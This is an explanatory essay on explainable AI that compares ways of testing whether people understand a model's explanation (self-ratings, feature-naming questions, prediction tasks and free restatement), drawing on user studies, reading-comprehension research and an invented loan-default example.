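# Restating a model's explanation in one's own words as a test of understanding

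## Model explanations and the ways to test whether users understand them

A machine-learning model takes inputs, such as a loan applicant's debts, savings and work history, and produces an output, such as a probability of default. With most modern models, nobody can tell from the computation why it produced one output and not another, because it involves thousands or billions of numbers that have no meaning individually. Developers therefore supply explanations, which are accounts of why the model produced a particular output, for people who have to act on it, such as a loan officer, a doctor, the applicant or an engineer looking for a fault. The research field that builds these accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI.

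People can fail to understand a model's explanation even when it is correct, so developers also need to test whether they have understood it. The most demanding test is to have people restate the whole explanation in their own words. Asking them which input mattered most and which least takes much less effort. Researchers also ask people how well they think they understood the explanation, or have them predict what the model will do next.

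### Why people get explanations

Part of the reason is legal. An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system.

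American credit law requires less. Under the official commentary of the CFPB (the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), a lender must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit but "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an application", as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from the trade association America's Credit Unions. The lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the residence was too short. An applicant who memorized such a notice would know which facts counted against them but not how.

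In a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, reported in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), legal compliance was a minor motive for building and using explanation tools. Respondents could name several goals, and 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% increasing trust, and 52.9% debugging. Only 8.8% (three people) mentioned regulations.

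### One loan decision, explained in several ways

An invented case makes the main kinds of explanation easier to compare. A lender's model gives an applicant a 63% risk of default, against an average of 30%. Five inputs, or features as the field calls them, account for the gap:

| Feature | Effect on the predicted risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +22 |
| Debt above 40% of income | +12 |
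| Short time in the job | +6 |
| Purpose of the loan | +1 |
| Savings | −8 |

This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for how far it moved the output up or down. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. In SHAP, the numbers always add up to the difference between this output and the average one, as they do here (30 + 22 + 12 + 6 + 1 − 8 = 63). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that attributions were the most frequent kind of explanation. Most were local, meaning they covered a single case. A global explanation covers the whole model, and readers can easily confuse the two. For example, the table doesn't imply that missed payments, the largest item for this applicant, are the largest for everyone.

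An explanation can also be a rule. For the same applicant, the rule might be "if there are missed payments and debt is above 40% of income, classify as high risk." A decision tree arranges such rules as branching questions. Unlike a column of numbers, rules show how conditions combine, but they don't show how much each condition contributed.

Counterfactual explanations start from the result the person would have liked. "Had your debt been below 40% of your income, the lender would have approved the loan" names a change that would have led to a different output, and it is the form closest to the Court of Justice's suggestion. It is useful to an applicant who wants to try again. It also leaves out most of the story, since an applicant could take it in perfectly and never learn that missed payments mattered more than debt. (Rong and colleagues list two further kinds: explanations by example,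 which point to similar cases, and explanations by concept, which describe an image, say, in terms of the objects or shapes in it.)

The written rationale is the kind of explanation that matters most for restating. It explains to a user in full why the model produced its output, including how the reasons affect one another. In the loan case, the rationale covers the same five features and adds that missed payments weigh this much only when debt is above 40% of income, and that the savings lowered the risk but were too small to offset the rest. Claims that relate one reason to another are links, and they change what a reader can work out. Someone with only the table would probably calculate that bringing the debt under 40% takes 12 points off the risk and leaves 51%. The first link shows that the risk would fall by more than that, because the missed payments would also weigh less.

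A feature attribution can be written in sentences without explaining how the features relate to each other. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, present one credit application in three versions. The first is a row of SHAP numbers. The second lists the features in prose, giving each one's rank and number. The third is a connected account in which the applicant's age counteracts the effect of the amount of credit requested, and the smaller features add to that shift. The second and third versions give much the same information about each feature, but the second leaves readers to connect the features themselves, and Cedro and Martens argue that this is where understanding fails.

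Rationales increasingly come from language models. A language model may write up another model's attributions or give reasons for its own answer, often as a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning that it produces along with the answer. Such text reads well, but Cedro and Martens warn that it is harder to control than text from a template and prone to hallucination, meaning fluent statements that have no basis. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what drove the output, and good prose is no evidence of it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the respondents either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

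### Four kinds of test

Felt understanding, or how well people think they have understood, is the easiest kind to measure, usually with a rating. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study built around an AI system that makes predictions about applicants, asked participants to rate their agreement with "this explanation is easy to understand" on a seven-point scale. Such ratings measure something real, but perceived and actual understanding often differ. Rong and colleagues found across the studies in their survey that explanations reliably raised people's sense that they understood the model but had mixed effects on tested understanding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) go further in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, which reports an experiment with a software assistant that taught people chess concepts. They conclude that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality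 or correctness. Satisfaction is slightly different from felt understanding, but a questionnaire that measures one will tend to pick up the other.

Closed questions have answers that a researcher can mark. The feature-naming question is the simplest: which feature was most important, and which least? For the loan, the answers are missed payments and the loan's purpose. Sivaprasad et al. (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, used a looser version in a study of predicted heart-disease risk. Participants picked the features they thought had influenced a patient's prediction, read the explanation, and picked again. (They then rated the statement that they understood how the model would behave for another patient, which is a question one could have tested by showing them another patient.)

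Other closed questions test whether people read too much into an explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, participants saw explanations for two sample applicants and were then asked whether a given feature was the most important one for all applicants, which explanations of single cases cannot show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) had 200 participants judge assertions, for instance that raising a person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would move the prediction from low risk to high. Some assertions concerned information in the explanation, and others concerned information it left open. A participant who confidently calls one of the latter true has read too much into the explanation.

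In a prediction test, the person has to use the explanation. The researcher shows a new case, or an old one with some inputs altered, and asks what the model will output. Researchers call this simulation. *CoAX* (2026) is a current example, with 335 participants and three datasets (wine quality, adult income and forest cover). Some participants had no explanation, and others had one of two kinds of feature explanation. After ten practice trials with feedback, they predicted the model's decision in 18 cases with the explanation in view and 18 without it. The researchers turned away another 165 people who failed what the paper describes as a straightforward comprehension check, so the results cover only the two thirds of recruits who already understood the basics. Variants of the test ask the person to change the inputs until the model's output changes, or to say when the model will be wrong.

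In a restatement test, a person explains without prompts why the model rated an applicant a high risk. They must give the reasons, say whether each raised or lowered the risk, and describe the links between them. A scorer then compares the answer with the model's rationale claim by claim. Studies of AI explanations have seldom done this. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) used a similar test, in which participants recalled aloud the features that had mattered to the AI's decision. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answers, and the researchers matched the words by hand to a list of ten variable names. Participants then moved each variable to the left or right of a screen to show whether it had lowered or raised the risk. These tasks covered features and directions but not links, so a participant who explained how two features depended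 on each other would have scored the same for recall as one who merely named both. Most of what researchers know about restatement comes from medicine, law, computing education and psychology.

### How rarely anyone runs them

Most explanation methods are never tested in any of these ways. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. The researchers reviewed these by hand and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 contained no human evaluation. The other 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, included some form of human study.

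The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "user" or "human" followed by words such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". It also left out workshop papers and anything not in English. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, assembled 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues counted. Suh and colleagues allow for a tenfold error, which would bring the share to 7%. Reviews with a narrower scope give higher figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and put the share at 11%. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks. An earlier review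 of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. The share therefore depends on which papers are reviewed, but none of these counts exceeds a fifth.

Even in medicine, papers that appear to include a user study often do not test the explanation with users. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened titles and abstracts for signs of a user study, then read the remaining 274 papers in full. They found that 84 had no user study and another 39 had not evaluated the explanation.

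Many of the existing studies also provide only weak evidence. Most of the 607 that Pičulin and colleagues analysed lack a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no real information. If Shymanski and colleagues are right that people like almost any explanation, researchers cannot distinguish a good explanation from an empty one without such a comparison. Of the 128 papers counted by Suh and colleagues, 13 did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

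User studies don't always test understanding; many measure trust or ease of use. Rong and colleagues surveyed 97 papers and list 22 under users' own sense of understanding and 25 under understanding of the model as shown by a task, with some papers in both groups. Eight examined whether people understood the explanation itself, which Rong and colleagues call an important sanity check. A restatement measures this kind of understanding more directly than the other two.

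## What it means to understand an explanation

People use the word "understand" for at least four different things, and a restatement test measures only some of them. Suppose the applicant whose risk of default the model put at 63% has read the rationale and can repeat its most important sentence exactly: missed payments weigh this much only when debt is above 40% of income. This shows only that she remembers the words, since people can also memorize a line from a song in a language they don't speak.

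To understand the explanation, the borrower also has to see that it makes the effect of her missed payments depend on how much she owed, so the same missed payments would have counted for less if she had owed less.

Understanding the model is a larger task than understanding the rationale, because the rationale covers one decision and the model handles every applicant. A reader could follow every sentence of the rationale and have no idea how the model would treat a self-employed person with no debts. The engineer who built the model might be able to predict its output for most applicants without having read the rationale. If the rationale is unfaithful, a reader can understand it perfectly well and still be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

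Felt understanding is the reader's feeling that the explanation makes sense to her. She can have it with or without any of the other kinds of understanding.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing distinction between functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, and structural understanding, which is insight into how it works. (It also cites a similar pair of terms, "enabledness" and "comprehension", each of which can range from shallow to deep.) A loan officer who can predict which files a model will flag has functional understanding, even if she can't say how the model arrives at its numbers. Mindlin and colleagues measured functional understanding, which they consider easier to measure, by having people predict the model's output. Rong and colleagues likewise define understanding as the user's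 grasp of how the model operates. These definitions suit their purposes, but a study that uses them can report a gain in understanding without checking what participants took the explanation to mean.

### What a reader takes from a text

Rong and colleagues also noticed that user studies of AI explanations rarely cite research on cognition. This is a pity, because psychologists of reading have a well-developed account of what it means to understand a text. Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk set it out in *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983), and Kintsch developed it in *Comprehension* (1998). He distinguished three levels at which a reader represents a text.

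The lowest level is the surface, meaning the exact words and their order. Above it is what Kintsch called the textbase, the set of propositions the text states, regardless of wording. "The savings lowered the risk" and "the risk came down because of the savings" differ on the surface but express the same proposition. A proposition can also contain other propositions. For example, the condition in the loan rationale joins a claim about missed payments to a claim about debt, and a reader can understand both claims but miss the condition that joins them.

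The highest level is the situation model, the reader's own picture of what the text describes, which combines the text with what the reader already knew. (This "model" is in the reader's head and is not a machine-learning model.) In a 1994 article, *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning*, Kintsch illustrated the difference with a short medical passage. According to the passage, when a baby has a septal defect, the blood cannot get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs and therefore looks purple. A reader who knows nothing about the heart can still recall this and correctly answer why the blood looks purple. To have a situation model, the reader must know that a septal defect is a hole in the wall between two sides of the heart, and that it lets blood on its way to the lungs mix with blood that has already been there.

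Experiments support separating these levels, since memory for each fades at a different speed. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch and colleagues, 1990) tested people's memory for sentences from short stories at intervals of up to four days. Memory for the wording disappeared and memory for the stated content weakened, but memory for the situation persisted. Someone who restates a rationale a minute after reading it can therefore rely on wording they will have forgotten a few days later.

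An answer in fresh words can show that the reader has understood the text at the level of the textbase. If the applicant writes "the missed payments only count this heavily because I owe more than 40% of what I earn", she has restated the same proposition in different words. To show that she has a situation model, her answer needs something more, such as the inference that getting her debt below 40% of her income would cut her risk by more than the table's 12 points. The rationale never states this, so she could only have worked it out by understanding how the two facts interact.

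But a restatement task doesn't require such additions. A scorer who checks an answer claim by claim against the rationale might even mark this one as an error, because the rationale doesn't contain it. So a correct restatement with nothing extra doesn't show whether the person has a situation model and followed the instructions, or has only the textbase.

### Six abilities

Philosophers have approached the same question through what an understanding person can do. They mostly agree that someone can possess a correct explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by heart, so they need to say what is missing. Alison Hills's answer in "Understanding Why", published in the journal *Noûs* in 2016, is a group of abilities. To understand why something is so, on her account, a person must correctly believe that a certain reason explains it. They must also be able, in the right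 circumstances, to do six things with that reason. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

| Ability | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Read the rationale and see how debt and missed payments combine |
| Explain in one's own words | Restate the rationale |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Given the missed payments, the high debt and the small savings, conclude that the model would rate the risk as high |
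| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Given missed payments and debt at 25% of income, conclude that the missed payments would add less |
| Given the conclusion, find the reason | Told that this applicant got a high rating, give the reasons for it |
| Given a similar conclusion, find a similar reason | Told that another applicant with missed payments got a much lower rating, suggest that their debt was below 40% |

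Explaining in one's own words is only one of the six, and a restatement test uses it as a proxy for the others. There is some justification for this. A person can hardly give a full account in their own words without having followed the account they read, and a full account contains the reasons, the conclusion and the information needed for similar cases. For example, anyone who can correctly state that missed payments weigh this much only when debt is above 40% of income has all the information they need about an applicant whose debt is 25% of income.

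A person can have the information in an explanation without being able to use it. Teachers regularly meet students who can state a rule but can't apply it to the next problem, and someone who can restate the rationale for a loan decision may fail in the same way. Handling similar cases requires going beyond the text, which restating it never does. Someone could also sort new applicants correctly and still be unable to explain how. Hills treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a person may have some of the abilities fully and others weakly. A good restatement is direct evidence that the person can put the explanation in their own words, and fair evidence that they followed it. It also gives some reason to expect that they can handle similar cases, but a tester who cares about that ability has to ask about a similar case.

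The feature-naming question is also narrow by Hills's account. Naming missed payments as the most important feature is a small part of finding the reasons for a given conclusion, and it involves none of the other abilities in the account.

### Three difficult cases

A man could rewrite the rationale with a thesaurus. For the condition about debt, he writes that "late instalments count so heavily solely where borrowing exceeds two fifths of earnings." His sentence is correct and keeps hardly a word of the original. But when asked whether late instalments would count as heavily for someone with hardly any debt, he says yes, which contradicts what he wrote.

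He knows what the individual words mean but has not understood the proposition that joins them, so in Kintsch's terms he is somewhere between the surface and the textbase. On Hills's account he fails on the similar case, and he probably hasn't explained anything in his own words either, since he only replaced words one at a time. But a scorer sees only the sentence he wrote. An answer that changes the structure, for example by reversing the condition ("if she had owed less, the missed payments wouldn't have hurt her so much"), is better evidence of understanding than one that changes only the vocabulary, because he could not have produced it by substituting words.

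In the opposite case, a woman grasps the condition but can't express it, perhaps because she is reading in her second language. When she is shown pairs of applicants with the same missed payments but different debts, she always points to the one whose missed payments would count for more, but she writes only "payments bad, debt bad". She has a situation model and most of Hills's abilities. Hills's phrase about the right circumstances applies here, since she could presumably explain the decision in her first language or with a drawing. Some skills are hard to put into words in any language. A restatement test would wrongly mark her as failing to understand.

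An experienced loan officer could agree with the rationale on almost every point without having read it. Drawing on twenty years of watching people repay loans or fail to, he writes that missed payments are most worrying when the borrower is already deep in debt, and that modest savings don't make up for it. Hills argues that a person can understand why something is so despite some kinds of luck that would rule out knowledge. She might therefore allow that he understands why the model rated this applicant as it did, provided his guess about its reasons is right. But his answer can't be evidence that he understood the explanation, because he never saw it.

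Studies that use prediction have dealt with this problem by measuring people beforehand. Mindlin and colleagues had 200 lay participants predict a model's classifications of people's incomes before seeing any of its predictions or explanations, to measure how well they could do by intuition alone. The participants then studied cases with explanations and predicted the original cases again. Mindlin and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues for leaving out the initial predictions, because without them nobody can attribute the understanding participants showed to the explanations.

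The same remedy would work for restatement. Before people read the rationale, a tester can ask them why they think the model decided as it did, then credit them only for what they add after reading it. It also helps if the rationale contains details that general knowledge doesn't supply. The loan officer could have guessed that debt makes missed payments worse, but not that the threshold was 40%. If the rationale contradicted ordinary lending wisdom, his prior knowledge would count against him, because he would confidently write down the usual reason instead of the model's.

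### The illusion of explanatory depth

In each of these cases, the person's own opinion of how well they understood would have helped little. The thesaurus user may well feel that he understood everything. The best-known evidence that people overestimate their understanding comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants first learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next, and rated their understanding again. Afterwards they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's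 explanation and gave another rating. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. People find out at once whether they can name a capital, but they can believe for years that they understand a mechanism because nobody asks them to explain it. An AI's rationale is also an account of what led to what, so the larger overestimate probably applies to it too.

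A recent replication gives an idea of the size of the effect. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, had 51 students at Lehigh University rate ten devices from the original study and explain five of them. The instructions urged them to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". Their average rating fell from 4.23 before writing to 3.54 after, a drop of about 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. (The significance test appears to treat the 255 pairs of ratings as independent, although each student supplied five, so it overstates the certainty. The size of the drop is unaffected.)

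The changes in rating varied a good deal around the average. Across the five devices, 52% of the ratings fell, 31% stayed the same and 16% rose. For the zipper, almost two thirds of the students lowered their rating. For the flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the average drop was not statistically significant. So trying to explain something does not reliably correct a person's opinion of their own understanding.

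People's ratings of their own understanding run high for several reasons. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing its mechanism, because the question about mechanism is hard and they answer the easier one instead. Ordinary language encourages this. Someone who holds up a wireless speaker and asks "how does this work?" wants to know which button to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. Similarly, an applicant who says she understands the decision on her loan may mean that she knows what to do next, such as pay off some debt.

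If people read the question in different ways, part of the drop in ratings in the experiments could come from a change in what they think they are rating. Before writing, they may be rating how well they can use the device, and afterwards how well they know its mechanism. The size of this effect hardly matters for testing explanations, because a rating that depends on how each person reads the question is a poor measure in any case.

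The experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* make the ratings look even less reliable. In three preregistered studies, people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings for quite different things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. They had learned nothing about snow in the meantime and had presumably forgotten nothing, so if the rating measured what they knew about snow, it should not have changed. The finding also challenges an assumption researchers had held for about twenty years, that trying to explain a zipper lowers people's ratings because it shows them the gaps in what they know about zippers.

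All these experiments tested things that people believed they already understood, and no participant had just read an explanation before the first rating. A written rationale might shrink the illusion by supplying the missing steps, or enlarge it by reading smoothly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists mislead themselves, conjectures that the illusion grows when people mistake a shallow explanation from a source for a deep one. Chromik and colleagues (2021) did find an illusion of this kind among people who read AI explanations.

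People were rating their own understanding, so the fall in ratings doesn't mean that the explanations they wrote were bad. A modest person can write an excellent explanation and then lower their rating. To find out how good the explanations are, somebody has to read and judge them. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran a version of the procedure with children and had adults rate the children's explanations separately.

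Wilson and Marsh examined what about the written explanations correlated with the drop in ratings. Two coders counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the places where one part of the device acts on another, whether or not the links were true. Students who wrote fewer links lowered their ratings more, as did students who felt that their account was incomplete or lacked the big, important parts. How accurate students believed their accounts to be did not significantly predict the drop once the other measures were in the analysis. These are correlations from one small study, but they suggest that people notice when they run out of things to say more readily than they notice that they are wrong. Someone who writes a long, connected but mistaken account of a loan decision could finish it as confident as when they began.

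For the same reason, a researcher who collects both restatements and self-ratings has to decide which comes first. People who rate themselves after writing will tend to give lower ratings than people who do so before, even if both groups understood the rationale equally well. If one group writes a restatement while another only reads, the readers will probably report understanding more. To separate the effect of restating this rationale from the effect of explaining anything at all, the second group would need to explain something unrelated in writing, such as how a zipper works.

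## What naming the most and least important features can show

Unlike a rating of one's own understanding, a question about which features mattered most and least has a right answer, and answering it takes only a few seconds. But the applicant could correctly name missed payments as the most important feature and the purpose of the loan as the least without having understood the rationale.

### Why correct names are weak evidence

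The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who understands the loan rationale knows the direction of each feature's effect, the condition that ties missed payments to debt, and the trade-off between the savings and the rest.
2. A person can name the most and least important features correctly without knowing any of this.
3. People who don't know it will often name both correctly anyway, because they can guess, copy the label next to the largest number, or rely on what they already believed about lending.
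4. A full restatement has to include the directions, the condition and the trade-off, so people who don't know them will usually fail it.

If these are right, a correct restatement is better evidence of understanding than a correct pair of names.

Guessing is the smallest problem with asking people to name the most and least important features. With five features, there are 20 possible answers, since any of the five could be the most important and any of the remaining four the least. A guesser therefore gets both right 1 time in 20, a rate most testers could accept.

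Copying is harder to prevent. If the applicant can still see the explanation as a table or bar chart, she only has to find the largest number and read the label beside it. Hiding the explanation before asking helps a little, but she can still answer by remembering two labels.

People can also get the right answer from background belief, since missed payments are an obvious choice for the most important feature. The purpose of the loan is a less obvious choice for the least important one, so it is a good idea to ask for both.

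An applicant who correctly names the most and least important features could also still be wrong about the order of the other three, and about whether each of the five raised or lowered the risk. There are 6 possible orders and 32 patterns of direction, so the applicant could believe any of 192 combinations and still pass. (Anyone who knows that this applicant's risk is above average can rule out the pattern in which all five features lowered it.) These combinations cover only order and direction, so they leave out the condition that ties the missed payments to the debt.

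These figures overstate how uncertain a tester should be about a real applicant, since hardly anyone thinks missed payments make a borrower safer. But the tester knows this from common sense, not from the applicant's answer. Common sense helps less with a feature such as the number of existing loans, because several loans could suggest either experience or trouble.

A wrong answer can also be misleading. In the loan table, savings have the lowest number, −8, so an applicant may name them as the least important feature, even though their effect is the third largest in size. She may have misread the minus sign, or she may have understood the table but taken "important" to mean "important in raising my risk". A tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking which feature changed the risk most, up or down, and which changed it least.

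### What a pass and a failure are worth

How much a correct answer should change a tester's mind depends on how often people who don't understand also give it. Suppose that 100 of 200 applicants have understood the rationale, and the tester doesn't know which. The pass rates in this table are invented:

| | Feature-naming question | Strict restatement test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 100 who understand | 95 | 70 |
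| Passes among the 100 who don't | 60 | 10 |
| Probability that someone who passed understands | 61% (95 of 155) | 88% (70 of 80) |
| Probability that someone who failed understands | 11% (5 of 45) | 25% (30 of 120) |

Before either test, the probability that a given applicant understands is 50%. Passing the feature-naming question raises it to only 61%, while passing the restatement test raises it to 88%. But failing the feature-naming question is stronger evidence that an applicant hasn't understood than failing the restatement test. An applicant who can't name the features probably hasn't understood, whereas many who fail the restatement test have understood but write badly, too briefly, or in a second language.

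Each result changes the odds that an applicant understood by the same factor, even if the starting split isn't even. Passing the feature-naming question multiplies the odds by about 1.6 (95 divided by 60), and failing it divides them by 8. Passing the restatement test multiplies them by 7, and failing it divides them by 3. If 80% of applicants understood to begin with, a pass would raise the probability to 86% with feature naming and to 97% with restatement.

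The 60% pass rate among people who don't understand matters much more. If they could only guess, 5% of them would pass the feature-naming question, and a pass would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 95%. Feature naming would then be the better test as well as the easier one to run. The two tests are equally good at confirming understanding when about 14% of those who don't understand can name the features. The whole case against feature naming therefore depends on how often copying and background belief raise the figure above 14%.

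The restatement test's value depends on strict scoring. If a lenient scorer passes 90% of those who understand and 40% of those who don't, a pass raises the probability of understanding to only 69%, which isn't much better than feature naming.

A tester can also use both tests, starting with the feature-naming question because it takes less work. Of the 200 applicants, 45 would fail that question and wouldn't need to write a restatement. If the two results are independent among applicants who understand, and also among those who don't, about 92% of those who pass both will have understood. This is only slightly better than 88%, so the main benefit is having 45 fewer restatements to score. However, five of those 45 applicants would have understood the explanation and been rejected without a chance to restate it.

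### Feature naming in longer quizzes

Researchers often include feature-naming questions in a longer quiz. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin developed one for *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), which compared how several kinds of explanation affected people's understanding of a model. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) adapted the quiz for a new study and summarises the earlier results. According to that summary, explanations of single cases improved people's objective understanding, while explanations of the whole model improved their perceived understanding. The difficulty of the task also significantly affected how much explanations helped.

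Papantonis and Belle had 112 people in the United States judge whether various individuals earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that used eight features, such as age, education and weekly working hours. One group saw only the model's predictions. Two other groups also saw information about how certain or reliable the predictions were. The fourth group had all of this plus charts of how much each feature mattered, both for the individual and for the model overall. Afterwards everyone answered nine multiple-choice questions:

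- two on the most and least influential features overall
- one on the most influential feature for a particular person
- two on which of four changes to a person's details would reverse the prediction
- two on what the model would predict for a new person
- two on whether a given prediction was correct.

On the question about a particular person, 64% of the group with explanations answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. Those three groups had about 84 people in total, and the question had eight options, so blind guessing would have produced around ten correct answers. Instead, these people presumably relied on similar ideas about what determines a salary, and the model worked differently. This made it a good feature-naming question, because anyone relying on background belief got it wrong. A tester who can choose the case should look for one in which the most important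 feature is surprising.

The explanations helped more with some questions than with others. People who saw explanations scored 0.96 points higher, out of 2, on the two questions about overall feature importance than people who saw only predictions. They scored 0.89 points higher on identifying changes that would reverse a prediction and 0.50 points higher on predicting the model's output. They did no better at judging whether predictions were correct. Papantonis and Belle attribute this to practice, since every group had judged predictions throughout the experiment. A tester who had asked only about the most and least influential features would have seen the largest gain and might have expected the same gain on the other questions.

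The analysis compares groups on each kind of question separately, so the quiz results don't show whether people who can name features also understand the rest. The roughly 18 people who named the right feature for the particular person may or may not be the same people who could predict the model.

In the heart-disease study, where participants ticked every feature they thought had influenced the prediction, Sivaprasad et al. counted the share of features on which each person was wrong, whether by ticking one that hadn't mattered or by missing one that had. The average error among 49 participants ranged from 7% for a simple explanation of one patient's prediction to 30% for a complicated explanation of the whole model. Yet the complicated explanation received the highest average rating for understandability. (The differences between the ratings were too small to be statistically significant,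 so the safe conclusion is that ratings stayed level while errors rose fourfold.)

The ticks revealed a problem that the ratings missed. But, as Sivaprasad et al. acknowledge, a yes-or-no tick doesn't show how important one feature is relative to another. It also doesn't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, which made some of the errors hard to interpret. Several explanations contained an "even if" clause. In one example, a patient has a high risk because of his weight and his drinking, even though he isn't a heavy smoker. The scoring treated smoking as influential because the model had checked it while making its prediction. In the harder explanations, about half or more of the participants left out such features.

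Some of these participants may have overlooked the clause. Others may have understood it and concluded, correctly, that smoking was not a reason for the high risk. A written sentence from each participant would show which had happened. The savings in the loan rationale would cause the same problem, because they influenced the result but counted against it. Sivaprasad et al. blame the ambiguous wording of the explanations. They also found that most of the wrong ticks involved cholesterol, which appeared under several similar names, so some participants may have understood the reasoning but confused the labels.

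### What people add to an explanation

A person can correctly name the most important feature and still believe things about it that were not in the explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* provides the clearest evidence. One of its four explanations was a bar chart of how much a model relied on each of seven health measurements. The bars showed only size, not whether a high value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

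With the chart in view, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. One was in effect a feature-naming question. It said that the model uses all seven measurements and that glucose is the most important, though some participants saw a false version. 68% judged this statement correctly. The other said that increasing a person's body-mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show whether this is true, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". The paper's text gives no percentage for this statement, but its regression coefficients imply that only about 20% answered correctly.

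These two figures allow a rough check on the invented 60% in the loan calculation. If 68% were right about the most important feature and 20% were right about direction, at least 48% were right about the feature but wrong about direction. That is 60% of the 80% who read too much into the chart. The exact match is a coincidence, and recognising what one chart leaves out is only part of understanding. Still, the result suggests a false-pass rate far above 14% is realistic when people can see the chart. We have no similar check on the figures for restatement.

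A higher body-mass index probably does raise the predicted risk of diabetes in most such models, so participants who called the statement true may have been right about the model. Their mistake was to think that the chart showed this. The mistake is harmless until a model departs from common sense, which is when people most need an explanation.

Across its four explanations, the study found no significant relationship between how accurately participants read an explanation and how well they noticed what it left out (p = 0.10). Each participant judged only four statements testing each ability, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Participants who inferred more from the bar chart than it showed were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

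*Explanation Navigator* covers more kinds of question. After seeing explanations of scores for people who wanted a higher credit-card limit, participants in its online experiment answered five kinds of question, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Translated to the loan, the questions look like this:

| Question | Does the table of five features contain the answer? |
|---|---|
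| Which two features had the biggest effect on this applicant's risk? | Yes |
| Did her savings raise or lower the risk? | Yes |
| If her savings grew, would the risk rise or fall? | No |
| What could she change to bring the risk down to 50%? | No |
| Are missed payments the most important feature for every applicant? | No |

The questions about savings look almost identical, but answering them takes different information. The table shows that her present savings lowered the risk by 8 points compared with an average applicant, but not what would happen if she saved more. The model might lower the risk further, or it might treat all savings above a certain amount alike.

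Among the 54 people who saw a feature-importance chart and had no further help, 67.6% of answers were correct when the chart contained the information needed to answer, and 28.7% when it didn't. Interviews with nine other people show how this happens. All nine correctly ranked the features using the numbers on the chart. Four then used the same numbers to work out what would happen if a feature increased. One of them reasoned about three features with negative numbers that "their values were low and we need to increase them", but a negative number doesn't mean that a feature's value was too low.

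Asking which feature mattered most can encourage a misreading, because it implies that the explanation contains an answer. In the interviews, seven of the nine participants took the features in a counterfactual explanation to be the most important ones. In the loan case, someone who read the counterfactual about debt this way would name debt, when the right answer is missed payments. All nine also ranked features from curves that showed only how the score would change as one feature changed. One participant thought the steepest curve belonged to the feature that had affected the result most. A tester who asks about feature importance with explanations like these needs to offer "cannot tell" as an answer.

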